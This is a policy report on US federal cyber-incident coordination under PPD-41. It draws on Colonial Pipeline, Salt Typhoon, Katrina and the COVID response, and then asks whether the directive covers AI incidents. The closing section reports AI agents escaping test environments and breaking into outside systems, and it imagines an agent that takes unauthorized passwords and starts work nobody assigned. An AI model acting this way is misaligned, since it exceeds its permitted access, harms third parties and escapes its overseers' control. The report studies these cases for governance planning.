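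Later in May, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that oversees pipeline security, responded by legally requiring pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA.

The White House chose the Energy Department, rather than the FBI or CISA, to lead the response to the pipeline attack. On 10 May 2021, Liz Sherwood-Randall, a deputy national security adviser, called the department "the lead agency for incident response in this case", according to Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021). The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) calls the coordinating body an "interagency response group", and the administration does not appear to have described it as a Unified Coordination Group (UCG).

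This departed from PPD-41's usual division of roles. The choice makes sense if the most urgent problem was a possible fuel shortage, which the Energy Department understood better than the FBI or CISA.

The White House also had to choose between agencies with competing claims. TSA oversaw pipeline cybersecurity, but Sherwood-Randall did not mention the agency when she listed the group's members. Two years earlier, GAO had found that TSA had assigned only six people to the job, and some members of Congress and energy regulators had long wanted to transfer that job to the Energy Department. PPD-41 had left the rivalry unresolved, and the White House settled it for only this one incident.

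The Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident* credits the department with coordinating a "whole-of-government response" that helped Colonial resume operations quickly and safely. Blount's testimony is better evidence, although he had reasons to speak well of the government. He told senators that the Energy Department had given Colonial "one central conduit", which let the company brief many agencies at once. Because regulators were listening, they could quickly let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. Colonial dealt separately with the FBI and CISA on the investigation.

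Colonial remained in charge of its own recovery. It declined federal help with repairing its systems and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on 8 May. The pipeline was out of service until the following Wednesday. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. This was one of the clearest results any agency achieved in these incidents, but it came from law enforcement and did not depend on the Energy Department's lead role.

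### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US intelligence agencies link to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2024 Microsoft found some of the group's suspected intrusions into American telecoms companies. Officials feared that the hackers had reached the systems that handle wiretap requests, which could have shown China whom the US government was watching.

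Deputy secretaries of the main agencies met at the White House in October and set up a UCG, according to Nakashima's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the reported date as 8 October. The group was meant to ensure that all the agencies could see what the FBI, ODNI and CISA were doing. CyberScoop reported in December that it met several times a week.

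By then the government had been coordinating for about two months, and the hackers were still inside the telecom networks. Neuberger told reporters in early December that they had breached eight American telecoms companies, according to The Record. The Associated Press reported a total of nine by 27 December in *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (2024).

Investigators often find more victims as they look, so the rising count does not by itself show that the response failed. The hackers' continued access is more worrying. In October neither the government nor the companies knew how the hackers had first got in, which made them hard to remove. Officials expected the hackers to keep their access until the companies that owned the networks fixed their security, and PPD-41 gave the UCG no power to make the companies do so.

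The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, offered the best chance of an independent account. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 and linked it to PPD-41 by requiring DHS to convene it after any significant incident that led to a UCG. In 2024 the board published a highly critical report on a separate Chinese hack of Microsoft's cloud email.

The board was investigating Salt Typhoon when DHS dismissed its members on 20 January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. It had not yet reported on the campaign and appears not to have done so since. Biden's order had made the SolarWinds campaign the board's first subject, but the board began instead with a flaw in the widely used software Log4j and never published a review of SolarWinds. GAO's study is therefore the main official evidence on how UCGs perform, and it does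 not cover Salt Typhoon.

### The PHP flaws and other incidents since 2025

It is unclear whether agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group for any incident in 2025 or 2026. PPD-41 does not require them to announce one, so a lack of publicity would be weak evidence that none was formed.

On 21 October 2026 federal agencies warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and told organisations to update it immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). CISA published an alert the same day. On 26 October it added the flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are exploiting and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by that Thursday (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). CISA has statutory power to give civilian agencies such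 orders, so it did not need a UCG to act.

The amount of harm was still uncertain on 27 October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA declined to describe the attacks, and its definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. Two security companies had reported successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. A day later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and breached a network linked to the US government. Under PPD-41, officials could have treated the flaws as a significant incident before any of this happened.

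Some large companies are making their own plans for a crisis. In February 2026, a coalition including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and AT&T, a victim of the Salt Typhoon campaign, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators of essential services had lost faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. That loss of trust is a problem for PPD-41, which works best when victims call a federal agency early and share what they know.

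### Whether naming leads helped

Naming leads in advance probably shortened arguments over who was in charge. The FBI, CISA and ODNI took the same roles in all three known Unified Coordination Groups, under two presidents, and there is little sign that other agencies contested them. But nobody seems to have measured how long such arguments lasted before 2016, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Where PPD-41 had not settled which agency would lead, as between TSA and the Energy Department, the White House still had to choose one during the emergency.

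PPD-41's effect on outcomes is harder to see. Several of the best results, such as the Justice Department's recovery of the Colonial ransom and CISA's orders to civilian agencies, came from powers the agencies would have had anyway. PPD-41 more likely deserves credit for the FBI's same-day warning to CISA about Colonial and for the shared forum that agencies praised to GAO. Both saved some time and reduced confusion, but there is no good evidence on how much harm they prevented. A private company discovered both the SolarWinds campaign and some of the Salt Typhoon intrusions before the UCGs existed.

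### The objection that nobody is in charge

Portman made the main objection to the divided arrangement at a hearing in March 2021, when he asked officials whom Congress should hold accountable when a cyberattack happens. DeRusha replied that the UCG brought the agencies together and that "everybody has got a key role to play". Portman responded, "So if everyone is in charge, no one is in charge, right?", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *At HSGAC Hearing, Portman Presses Witnesses*. He also pressed DeRusha, Wales and Ugoretz on who was ultimately responsible for failing to stop or detect the SolarWinds campaign, and all three declined to answer directly, according to Defense One's *Where's the accountability for Solarwinds?* (2021).

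Wales defended the arrangement by saying that Congress had divided the work. The law makes each agency head responsible for the security of that agency's systems, and CISA is responsible for the help it gives agencies. He added that the government's ability to work together on cyber incidents had "never been stronger", because career officials at the FBI, CISA, ODNI and the NSA were cooperating more closely and avoiding duplicated effort. Portman pointed out that Wales was only comparing coordination with the past, and had not said it was as strong as it needed to be.

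Portman was partly asking who should have prevented SolarWinds or noticed it sooner. PPD-41 doesn't cover that, because it assigns roles only for responding to an incident. On the response itself, the directive's defenders have a reasonable case, because each main job had a named lead.

The objection is stronger when those jobs conflict, because no lead agency can resolve the conflict for the others. DeRusha's remark that NSC staff led the SolarWinds group suggests that they were in charge, rather than any of the agencies that PPD-41 names. In Wales's view, Congress intended the new post of National Cyber Director partly to improve White House coordination of incident response, but the post was still vacant.

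The experience of Blount, Colonial's chief executive, gives Portman some support. Blount told senators that a single channel for fuel and recovery had been "extremely valuable", and he had no strong preference about which agency ran it ("I am not saying one entity over the other").

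## What has confusion over who leads cost in other crises?

Two larger crises offer better evidence of the harm from unclear leadership than the cyber incidents since 2020, because official inquiries examined both crises in detail. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, confusion over who led delayed the evacuation of stranded people and probably caused some deaths. In early 2020, such confusion put people at risk of infection after the first evacuation flights from China, and weeks later FEMA had to take over the pandemic response without a plan for it. In both crises, though, shortages of staff, training or supplies probably did more damage overall.

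### Katrina's two federal leaders

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and the levees protecting New Orleans gave way. The storm was the first major test of the National Response Plan, which DHS had published that January under HSPD-5 and which the National Response Framework has since replaced.

The National Response Plan provided for two senior federal officials at the same disaster. The Stafford Act had already created the federal coordinating officer, who runs federal relief in one state and can commit federal money. The plan added a principal federal official, whom the Secretary of Homeland Security personally chose. It called this person "the lead federal official" but gave the post no authority to direct the coordinating officer or officials from other agencies. The Senate homeland security committee found in *Failures in National Response Plan* (2006) that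 both officials had coordination duties, which the plan did not clearly separate.

DHS had some warning of this. In April 2005, participants confused the two posts during a national exercise that DHS ran with 27 federal departments. A DHS report the next month noted confusion about roles "at all levels", but the department appears to have done little about it before August.

Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, first made FEMA's director, Michael Brown, the principal federal official. According to the White House review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the role's overlap with the coordinating officers caused no problem under Brown, because he already supervised them. The Senate committee objected to his appointment because the plan barred the principal federal official from keeping another job that could distract from the disaster, and because Brown had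 never taken the required training.

The overlap became a practical problem when Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard replaced Brown in September. Allen set up his own command in New Orleans and began directing operations, while William Lokey, the federal coordinating officer for Louisiana, worked with the state in Baton Rouge. A military task force under General Honoré was also taking requests directly from local officials. Jeff Smith, Lokey's counterpart in the state government, told the House select committee on Katrina that there were "literally three separate Federal commands". *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the committee's report, found ample evidence for his view. Lokey told Senate investigators that he was "not in charge of all the federal operations in the field".

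Allen had a higher title than a coordinating officer but less legal power, because only a coordinating officer could commit federal money or use the president's delegated authority to direct other agencies. Allen complained that when agencies disliked his instructions, they went to their Washington headquarters to get them reversed. In a statement quoted in the White House review, he said that "time equals lives saved."

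DHS eventually made Allen the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama as well. By then he had been principal federal official for almost two weeks according to the House committee, or about three according to the Senate. The change ended the overlap, but it demoted the existing coordinating officers to deputies. It was designed mainly for Louisiana and damaged an arrangement that had been working in Mississippi, where William Carwile, who had built a good relationship with state officials, resigned.

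### The declaration of 30 August

On Tuesday 30 August, the day after landfall, Chertoff declared Katrina an "incident of national significance", the plan's term for an event that needs a coordinated federal response. The House committee thought he should have done so by Saturday 27 August, when forecasters expected a category 4 or 5 hurricane to hit New Orleans.

The Senate committee pointed out that the declaration was redundant. Under the plan, any disaster or emergency the president declared under the Stafford Act automatically became an incident of national significance, and President Bush had declared an emergency in Louisiana that Saturday. Chertoff agreed, testifying, "I didn't need to do it." The Senate's reading fits the plan better, so the three-day gap probably did little harm in itself, but it suggests that the Secretary's office did not know the plan well.

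Two decisions Chertoff made at about the same time mattered more. He named Brown the principal federal official about 36 hours after the storm hit. Until then, Brown had only limited authority to order other agencies into action, according to federal documents described by the Sun Journal (2005). Chertoff could have given such orders before the storm, without waiting for a request from the states.

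Chertoff also waited until about 36 hours after landfall to convene the Interagency Incident Management Group, a body of senior officials meant to plan several days ahead. White House officials had pressed DHS to convene it before the storm. FEMA's teams did not start planning for the buses and boats needed to evacuate New Orleans until Tuesday evening, and these did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday. The House committee suggests in *A Failure of Initiative* that the group might have arranged them over the weekend, but concedes "we will never know".

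This delay is weaker evidence of harm from unclear leadership than it first appears, because the plan gave these decisions to Chertoff alone and he made them late. Confusion did play some part, since Chertoff described Brown, the principal federal official, as his "battlefield commander", a role the plan did not give that official.

### Requests that went astray

A town that needed federal help was supposed to ask the state. The state would then ask FEMA's coordinating officer, who could turn to the military or another agency. After Katrina, many people skipped some of these steps. Major General Bennett Landreneau, head of the Louisiana National Guard, asked for troops through an agreement between states, through the National Guard's national office, and directly from General Honoré. Lokey told the Senate committee that people "were asking everybody for everything", which left much duplication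 and many gaps. GAO's preliminary findings, quoted by PBS (2006), also describe "confusion about who should be advised of requests".

The same pattern appeared in rescue work. Several teams searched the same areas while nobody searched others, according to the White House review, and rescuers had no agreed place to take the people they saved. FEMA asked the Defense Department for help without knowing what the National Guard troops already there had been sent to do. Even requests that followed the rules could be slow, because getting active-duty forces to a disaster took 21 steps.

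In Louisiana, federal and state officials did not agree on joint priorities until 11 September, 13 days after landfall, and did not have a joint action plan until 14 September.

The clearest example of unclear leadership leading to harm is the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium where many residents had taken shelter. On Tuesday 30 August, Phil Parr of FEMA began planning a helicopter evacuation with National Guard officers in the building. They worked through most of the night and expected the evacuation to take 30 hours once it began on Wednesday morning. Before it began, Landreneau told the Guard to stop planning because Honoré would take charge. Neither Parr nor FEMA knew that the state had asked Honoré for help. Parr told senators that people left the Superdome 24 hours later than they would have under his plan.

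His estimate may be too favorable to his own plan, which nobody tested. But the cause of the delay is unusually clear, because Landreneau stopped a plan that was ready to start.

Hospitals had a similar problem, with worse results. They reported that Army and FEMA officials came to assess the situation, promised to return and never did. The House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* that confusion over who was responsible delayed evacuations, "with sometimes fatal consequences". This is the most direct link between unclear roles and deaths in the committee's chapter on command, but the committee does not say how many people died as a result. The National Response Plan helped create the confusion by making the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) the lead for medical care while leaving the government's disaster medical teams in FEMA. The two agencies did little to coordinate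 where the teams went.

The plan also made DHS and the Justice Department joint leads for public safety without dividing the work between them. The Senate committee found that this contributed to a late federal law enforcement response.

Some of the problems began before the storm. By late 2004 officials had nearly finished a supplement to the plan that listed, hour by hour, what each agency would send to a catastrophe without waiting for requests. The Defense Department withheld its agreement over who would pay for certain medical care. Agencies settled the dispute around 6 September 2005, eight days after landfall, apparently only after White House staff became involved. The supplement might have sped up deliveries, although the official who led work on it described it only as a way to send existing resources faster.

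Separate commands did not always make things worse. The Coast Guard captain in charge of air rescues thought that his centre and the National Guard's had coordinated well enough, and that having two divided the work effectively. The House committee still counted the arrangement as a lack of unity, but acknowledged that the rescuers had saved lives.

### What the inquiries found, and what Congress changed

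The inquiries agreed that leadership had been unclear but disagreed about why. House investigators found that failures at every level of government had led to deaths, while GAO faulted the lack of a single official in charge of the federal response, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). The House committee particularly criticised Chertoff, saying he carried out his duties under the plan "late, ineffectively, or not at all". The White House review focused more on the plan's structure and argued that the principal federal official needed more authority. The Senate committee also criticised the overlap between the two officials, but thought they failed to form a joint command in Louisiana mainly because state officials had too little training in the federal system.

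Congress did not follow the White House's advice on the principal federal official. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 wrote into law the limits on the post, which barred its holder from directing the coordinating officer or other officials. It also made FEMA's administrator the president's main adviser on emergency management, in response to a House finding that President Bush did not appear to have received adequate advice from a senior disaster professional. *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, by Congressional Research Service analysts Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), explains that the Act also required DHS to develop what became the National Response Framework.

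DHS had also revised its plan after the storm, but an article in Domestic Preparedness found that significant weaknesses remained. The public and politicians expected the principal federal official to take command, but the plan still allowed that person only to coordinate.

### The first flights from Wuhan

In late January 2020 the State Department began flying Americans home from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the coronavirus outbreak began. HHS quarantined them on military bases. By 17 February it had taken in 808 people from the Wuhan flights and 329 from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship in Japan with an outbreak on board.

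GAO's *HHS Should Clarify Agency Roles for Emergency Return of U.S. Citizens* (2021) describes how three parts of HHS disagreed about who was responsible. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) normally runs the programme for Americans returning in an emergency. The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) handles health emergencies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can order people into quarantine.

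The dispute began over how to classify the flights. ACF started to follow its plan for "repatriations", under which it would lead. According to ACF, HHS lawyers then decided that the flights were an evacuation and quarantine, which fell under CDC's authority. CDC said nobody had told it about the decision. None of the three agencies could explain to GAO how an evacuation differed from a repatriation, or which plan applied to one. An AI incident could raise the same difficulty if control incidents and cybersecurity incidents had different lead agencies and agencies disagreed about which kind they were facing.

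Responsibility then moved several times in five days:

- On 25 January ACF and California began preparing to receive the passengers at Ontario airport, near Los Angeles.
- On 27 January CDC decided that California's housing plans could not keep potentially infectious people apart.
- On 28 January HHS chose March Air Reserve Base instead, and most of the state's staff did not move there.
- On 29 January ASPR took operational control, and the first flight landed the same day.

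ASPR's management team did not arrive until 31 January. ACF, CDC and the State Department all told GAO that ASPR was in charge, but ASPR's staff at the base believed they were there to support ACF and CDC. A 2018 draft agreement gave ASPR control of emergency repatriations, but ACF said the two agencies had never finalised it.

For the first three days, staff at the base received informal and inconsistent advice about protective equipment, and people doing the same job wore different gear. An ACF official told staff to take theirs off at a meeting with passengers to avoid "bad optics". ACF and ASPR had expected CDC to manage infection control, whereas CDC thought each agency was responsible for its own staff, and this confusion put staff at risk.

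The effect of confusion over who led is harder to trace in the quarantine order. CDC at first asked passengers to stay voluntarily for 72 hours. When one tried to leave the base, the county issued its own order to hold that person. A federal order followed on 31 January, two days after the flight landed. GAO attributes the delay partly to confusion over who was in charge, but HHS said CDC had chosen a voluntary quarantine because the passengers had been screened before departure. The delay could therefore reflect poor judgement rather than confusion over who was in charge.

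No passenger on the first flight tested positive, and ACF reported no suspected or confirmed cases among its staff. Across all the Wuhan flights, doctors diagnosed three people. The confusion created a serious risk, but GAO does not report that it led to any infections.

The Diamond Princess flights were probably more dangerous. ASPR's leaders allowed passengers who had tested positive to fly with others, against CDC guidance and a warning from ASPR's own staff in Japan. State Department officials said CDC's leaders had also approved, which CDC denied. Doctors later diagnosed 43 of the 329 passengers with COVID-19, but many may have caught the virus on the ship, and the crew isolated the known cases on the planes. It is unclear whether anyone was infected on the flights.

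HHS still hasn't fully settled its agencies' roles in emergency repatriations. ACF published new plans in October 2024, and CDC agreed to its part in them. In December 2025 ACF told GAO that ASPR had no role, but a month later ACF had not shown that ASPR agreed.

### The move from HHS to FEMA

The national response to the pandemic changed leaders too. The table draws on a chronology by Lee and colleagues.

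| Date in 2020 | Who led |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Alex Azar, Secretary of HHS, as head of a new White House task force |
| 31 January | Azar declares a public health emergency; by law, he leads the federal health and medical response |
| 26 February | Vice President Mike Pence leads the whole response; Azar still chairs the task force |
| 13 March | HHS remains lead agency; FEMA coordinates aid under a nationwide Stafford Act emergency |
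| 18–20 March | FEMA becomes lead agency; HHS keeps the health and medical response |

FEMA had little time to prepare. On 4 March it said it was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration, and it did not yet have a seat on the White House task force. FEMA declined a House subcommittee's invitation to testify about the response because it did not think there was much it could say. On 13 March HHS released a pandemic plan that again named HHS as the lead agency, but that part of the plan was out of date within a week.

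The plan did let HHS ask for FEMA's help with coordination, and it let the two work through a unified coordination group if the virus spread widely. They formed one on 20 March. So the change was partly planned, but FEMA concluded in its own review that existing plans "did not account for FEMA taking a lead agency role during a pandemic", and that this affected its ability to coordinate the response. Its regional pandemic plans either did not exist or ignored differences in what each area could do for itself.

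FEMA's role was also hard to understand from outside. On 19 March, *Where has FEMA been during coronavirus response?* (Folmer and Margolin, 2020) reported that FEMA described itself as the lead coordinating agency "on behalf of HHS and the White House task force". For several days its officials had refused to give any concrete example of its work beyond planning. Bloomberg Law described FEMA as coordinating the overall response while HHS led on health and medicine, two jobs that overlap almost completely in a pandemic.

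There were good reasons to bring in FEMA, which had a national coordination centre, experience of moving supplies and access to the Disaster Relief Fund. By the end of 2021 it had spent about $90 billion from the fund on the pandemic. But FEMA is not known to have led the response to a public health emergency before, and it had never had to deliver aid for major disasters in every state at once. It therefore had to learn the job after the virus had begun to spread.

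### Medical supplies and the high-risk list

Hospitals were short of masks, gowns and other protective equipment before FEMA took over. BuzzFeed News reported that critics had already attacked the White House task force over those shortages, and that President Trump assigned FEMA to fix the supply chain. The change of lead cannot have caused the original shortage, but it may have slowed efforts to relieve it. FEMA's 2018 pandemic plan gave it no role in managing medical supplies nationwide.

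By September 2020, HHS and FEMA, with help from the Defense Department, had made "numerous, significant efforts" to reduce supply shortages, according to GAO. That month, GAO recommended that HHS work with FEMA on plans for the rest of the pandemic. HHS had not done so by January 2022, and GAO said this contributed to the supply shortage at that time (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS falling short in handling public health crises, GAO says*).

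That is the strongest official statement linking the divided responsibility to a lack of supplies, but GAO blamed HHS for a missing plan, which is a narrower charge than confusion over who led. A joint plan could have helped the agencies spot shortages sooner and decide who should get scarce goods first, though it could not have produced the goods by itself.

In the same month GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List, which identifies the parts of government most in need of reform or close oversight. GAO based the decision on more than a decade of work, so the problems long predated the pandemic. They included difficulty establishing clear roles, poor data and weak communication, according to KTVZ's *HHS is at ‘high-risk’ of failing to respond to future public health*. By April 2023 HHS had not implemented 91 of GAO's 155 recommendations on the subject.

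### How much of the harm came from unclear leadership

Officials had reasons to blame each other, so their accounts may overstate how much of what went wrong was due to the confusion over leadership that the inquiries describe vividly. FEMA staff said Louisiana's command was dysfunctional, while state officials blamed the three federal commands. A fairer test is whether a clear lead, with the same staff and supplies, would have prevented the harm.

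A lack of warning explains very little of what went wrong in Katrina. Fifty-six hours before landfall, the forecast implied an extremely high risk that the storm would flood most of New Orleans, and a FEMA exercise had predicted 60,000 deaths from such a hurricane. The Senate committee likewise concluded in *Government Response* (2006) that there had been warnings but too little preparation.

The lack of working telephones and trained staff explains much more. Louisiana's parishes could not hold a conference call with the state for 11 days. The state's emergency office had fewer than 50 employees, and FEMA later estimated that its response team in Louisiana had only a quarter of the staff it needed. Even an excellent leader would have struggled to direct people who were unreachable or had not arrived.

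These shortages also caused some of the confusion. When floods destroyed command centres and cut off communications, officials could no longer work out who was doing what. The House committee wrote in *A Failure of Initiative* that "overwhelmed organizations cannot achieve unity of command." Some of the confusion that seems to have caused the poor response was therefore a result of the disaster.

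Mississippi provides a rough comparison, with the same storm, the same national plan and the same confusing pair of federal posts. Carwile also complained of having too few qualified staff. Yet federal and state officials in Mississippi set up a working joint command after two or three days of chaos, while those in Louisiana took weeks. Carwile and his state counterpart, Robert Latham, credited earlier training and their close relationship. Training cannot account for the whole difference, because Mississippi did not have the prolonged flooding that New Orleans did. The comparison still suggests that people who know each other and have practised together can work around a badly designed plan.

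On this evidence, unclear leadership caused perhaps a day's delay at the Superdome, some of the delays at hospitals and much of the duplicated searching. The late arrival of buses had more to do with Chertoff's slowness. In 2020 unclear leadership was probably the main cause of the muddle at March Air Reserve Base, because officials had only a few hundred passengers to handle and a military base to house them. It was probably a minor cause of the national shortage of protective equipment, which existed before the lead changed.

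Political will is the hardest factor to separate from confusion over who leads. How much a president cares about a problem can affect both how quickly disputes between agencies are settled and whether a clear plan is followed. President Trump moved the lead to FEMA within days of declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, but he could have involved the agency in January.

### Both crises already had a named lead

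The most serious objection to drawing lessons from these cases is that they already had designated leads. In 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security was in charge of managing domestic incidents under HSPD-5. In 2020 the Secretary of HHS was the lead for public health emergencies under both statute and the government's pandemic plan. Even the Wuhan flights had a designated lead, ACF. If confusion followed anyway, another designation might achieve very little.

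This objection is largely right about designation on its own. Officials had not read the plans or practised them enough. According to the Senate committee, a general who helped run the military task force in Louisiana read the National Response Plan on his way there. None of the pandemic exercises from 2005 to 2019 that GAO reviewed included a repatriation.

Designating a lead agency may still be useful. In most of these cases, the formal arrangement was ambiguous or broke down as soon as officials used it. Chertoff had overall responsibility, but his department's plan gave two officials under him overlapping jobs. ACF lost its lead role when HHS lawyers chose a different term for the flights. A designation that was clear and held up in use would be more useful than the ones that failed, though these cases don't show how much more.

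### What the failures had in common

Plans that named two leads caused trouble mainly where the leads' work overlapped. DHS and the Justice Department could not both run policing without deciding who did what, and HHS and FEMA had the same problem with medical teams. But the Coast Guard and the National Guard ran separate air rescue centres without much apparent harm. Two leads can work if they have distinct jobs and agree on the boundary beforehand.

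Changing the lead during a crisis created problems even when the new lead was better suited to the job. Allen was better trained than Brown, and FEMA was better equipped than HHS to move supplies across the country. But each new lead had to build a team and learn the situation while the emergency continued. ASPR had the least time, because it took control on the day the passengers landed, two days before its management team arrived.

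Several leads also lacked the means to do the job. Allen could not spend money until DHS gave him a second title. In 2020, FEMA had plenty of money but no national plan for medical supplies, and HHS had legal authority but not enough logistical capacity. In Mississippi, Carwile had money and legal authority but too few trained people. He told the Senate committee that the emergency teams on his roster "were reported as ready", but he did not think they were.

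## Would PPD-41 already cover an AI incident?

PPD-41 names lead agencies only for events that officials classify as significant cyber incidents, so who leads the response to an AI incident could depend on how officials label it, as happened with the Wuhan flights. As written, the directive would cover an AI-assisted attack on a power company, the theft of a model and probably a large outage at an AI provider. It would not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and it would only partly cover control incidents. The White House does not appear to have published how it thinks the directive applies to AI.

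### How the definition applies to AI

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident must be an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network". Almost any use of a frontier model meets the network condition, because the model runs in a data centre and its users reach it online. The word "event" is more restrictive. If a developer finds that its new model could run a devastating cyberattack, nothing has yet happened on a network, and PPD-41 probably does not apply. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argues that no federal plan covers a system crossing a dangerous capability threshold.

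To fall under PPD-41, an event must also "actually or imminently" put something in danger. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA requires only a foreseeable risk for a near-miss, so some of the near-misses it describes would fall outside PPD-41.

The definition's most important requirement is that the event endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or information. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and an outage removes availability. A model that answers a dangerous question about viruses affects none of these, since every computer keeps working normally. Wrong answers are harder to classify. Tampering with a model's training data damages its integrity, but a model that was unreliable from the start has arguably lost none.

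The definition that Raunak and Cihon quote from CISA's 2025 playbook on AI cybersecurity covers only events that cause danger "without lawful authority". PPD-41 is broader in that respect because it has no such condition, so it could cover an agent that does damage using passwords its operator gave it. However, an agent that only broke its operator's security policy could cause an incident under federal information security law but not under PPD-41.

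An AI agent that opened the valves at a water plant would probably cause a cyber incident under PPD-41, which covers infrastructure that computers control. However, NIST, NSA and CISA place an agent's unauthorised control of physical machinery outside the cyber domain.

Under the directive, a cyber incident can also include a weakness in security procedures or internal controls that a "threat source" could exploit. A poorly secured test environment might qualify before any agent escaped from it. That depends on whether an AI agent can be a threat source, a term the directive does not define.

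Many AI incidents would still be too small to have a lead agency, because a significant incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country. However, harm to public confidence counts, and officials may consider related incidents together. These rules could have mattered in the summer of 2026, when several companies' models escaped from test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have occurred. A thousand escapes into minor websites could damage public confidence even if each did little harm. PPD-41 does not define "related", so it is unclear whether similar failures at competing companies would count as a group.

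### Six invented incidents

**Criminals shut down a power company.** A criminal group uses a commercial AI model to break into a power company and cuts off electricity to two cities. PPD-41 applies in full. The FBI, CISA and ODNI take their usual roles, and the Energy Department joins them as the agency for the sector. They can start without knowing that the attackers used AI, which is an advantage. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says it may be unclear whether a cyber or biological incident is AI-driven at all. The directive gives the AI developer no set role, although the developer could close the attackers' accounts and may hold useful logs. This gap is small, because a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) can invite companies to take part.

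**A foreign intelligence service steals a model.** It copies the weights of an unreleased model from the developer. This is a breach of confidentiality, and the likely harm to national security makes it significant even before anyone misuses the model. The FBI, CISA and ODNI lead again. CISA can help the developer close the security hole, but nobody can reliably take back the copy. Officials would urgently need to know what the stolen model can do, and PPD-41 does not assign any agency to find out. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which works on testing frontier AI, would be an obvious choice.

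**A test agent enters outside systems.** A developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent, without being told to, leaves the test environment and copies files from a hospital supplier. PPD-41 covers the intrusion because its definition does not require a human attacker. Whether the incident is significant depends on the files and on any disruption to hospitals. If it is significant, the three usual agencies lead. They may learn of it late, since the directive requires only federal agencies to notify other agencies. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI apparently did not know until about a week later, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). The directive also leaves open who decides when the developer can safely run the agent again.

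**An agent breaks its limits inside the developer's network.** The agent obtains unauthorized passwords and starts work that nobody assigned, but it never reaches an outside system. Taking the passwords endangers confidentiality, so this is probably a cyber incident. If the agent had only misused access it already had, without putting any system or data at risk, PPD-41 would not apply. In either case, officials would struggle to show that harm to the country was likely, so the developer would handle the incident without a federal lead.

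Federal officials might never hear about an AI incident. CNAS reports the view of Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should report. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), the new federal task force on AI, said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Neither requirement specifies which federal agency would act on a report.

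**A model helps someone make a pathogen.** Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a chatbot's advice to produce a dangerous virus, and people in one city fall ill. PPD-41 would not apply, because the model and every computer involved worked normally. HHS would lead the health response, and the FBI would lead the criminal investigation if this was terrorism. Doctors and detectives might not discover the chatbot's part for weeks. Once they did, the FBI could ask the developer to preserve the man's conversations as part of its investigation. Someone would also need to check whether other users had received similar help, but no plan clearly assigns that task.

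**A widely used AI service fails.** A faulty update takes down an AI service that hospitals use to schedule operations and banks use to check payments. PPD-41 probably applies, since the service is unavailable and the directive's opening lists malfunction among the dangers to networks. CISA would lead most of the work, with HHS and the Treasury advising on their sectors. The FBI would have little to do once it had ruled out an attack. The provider would decide which customers to reconnect first, and PPD-41 gives no agency the power to make it start with hospitals.

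| Incident | Does PPD-41 apply? | Who would lead | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to shut down a power company | Yes | FBI, CISA and ODNI, with the Energy Department for its sector | A set role for the AI developer |
| Foreign service steals a model's weights | Yes | FBI, CISA and ODNI | An agency to assess what the stolen model can do |
| Test agent enters outside systems | Yes, though the incident may not be significant | FBI, CISA and ODNI if it is significant | Someone to decide when the agent can run again |
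| Agent breaks its limits inside the developer's network | Sometimes, but the incident would rarely be significant | The developer | A federal agency responsible for following up |
| Model helps someone make a pathogen | No | HHS for health, FBI for a terrorism investigation | An agency to look for other users who got similar help |
| AI service fails at hospitals and banks | Probably | Mainly CISA, with HHS and the Treasury for their sectors | Power to set the order of restoration |

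### Where the roles fit badly

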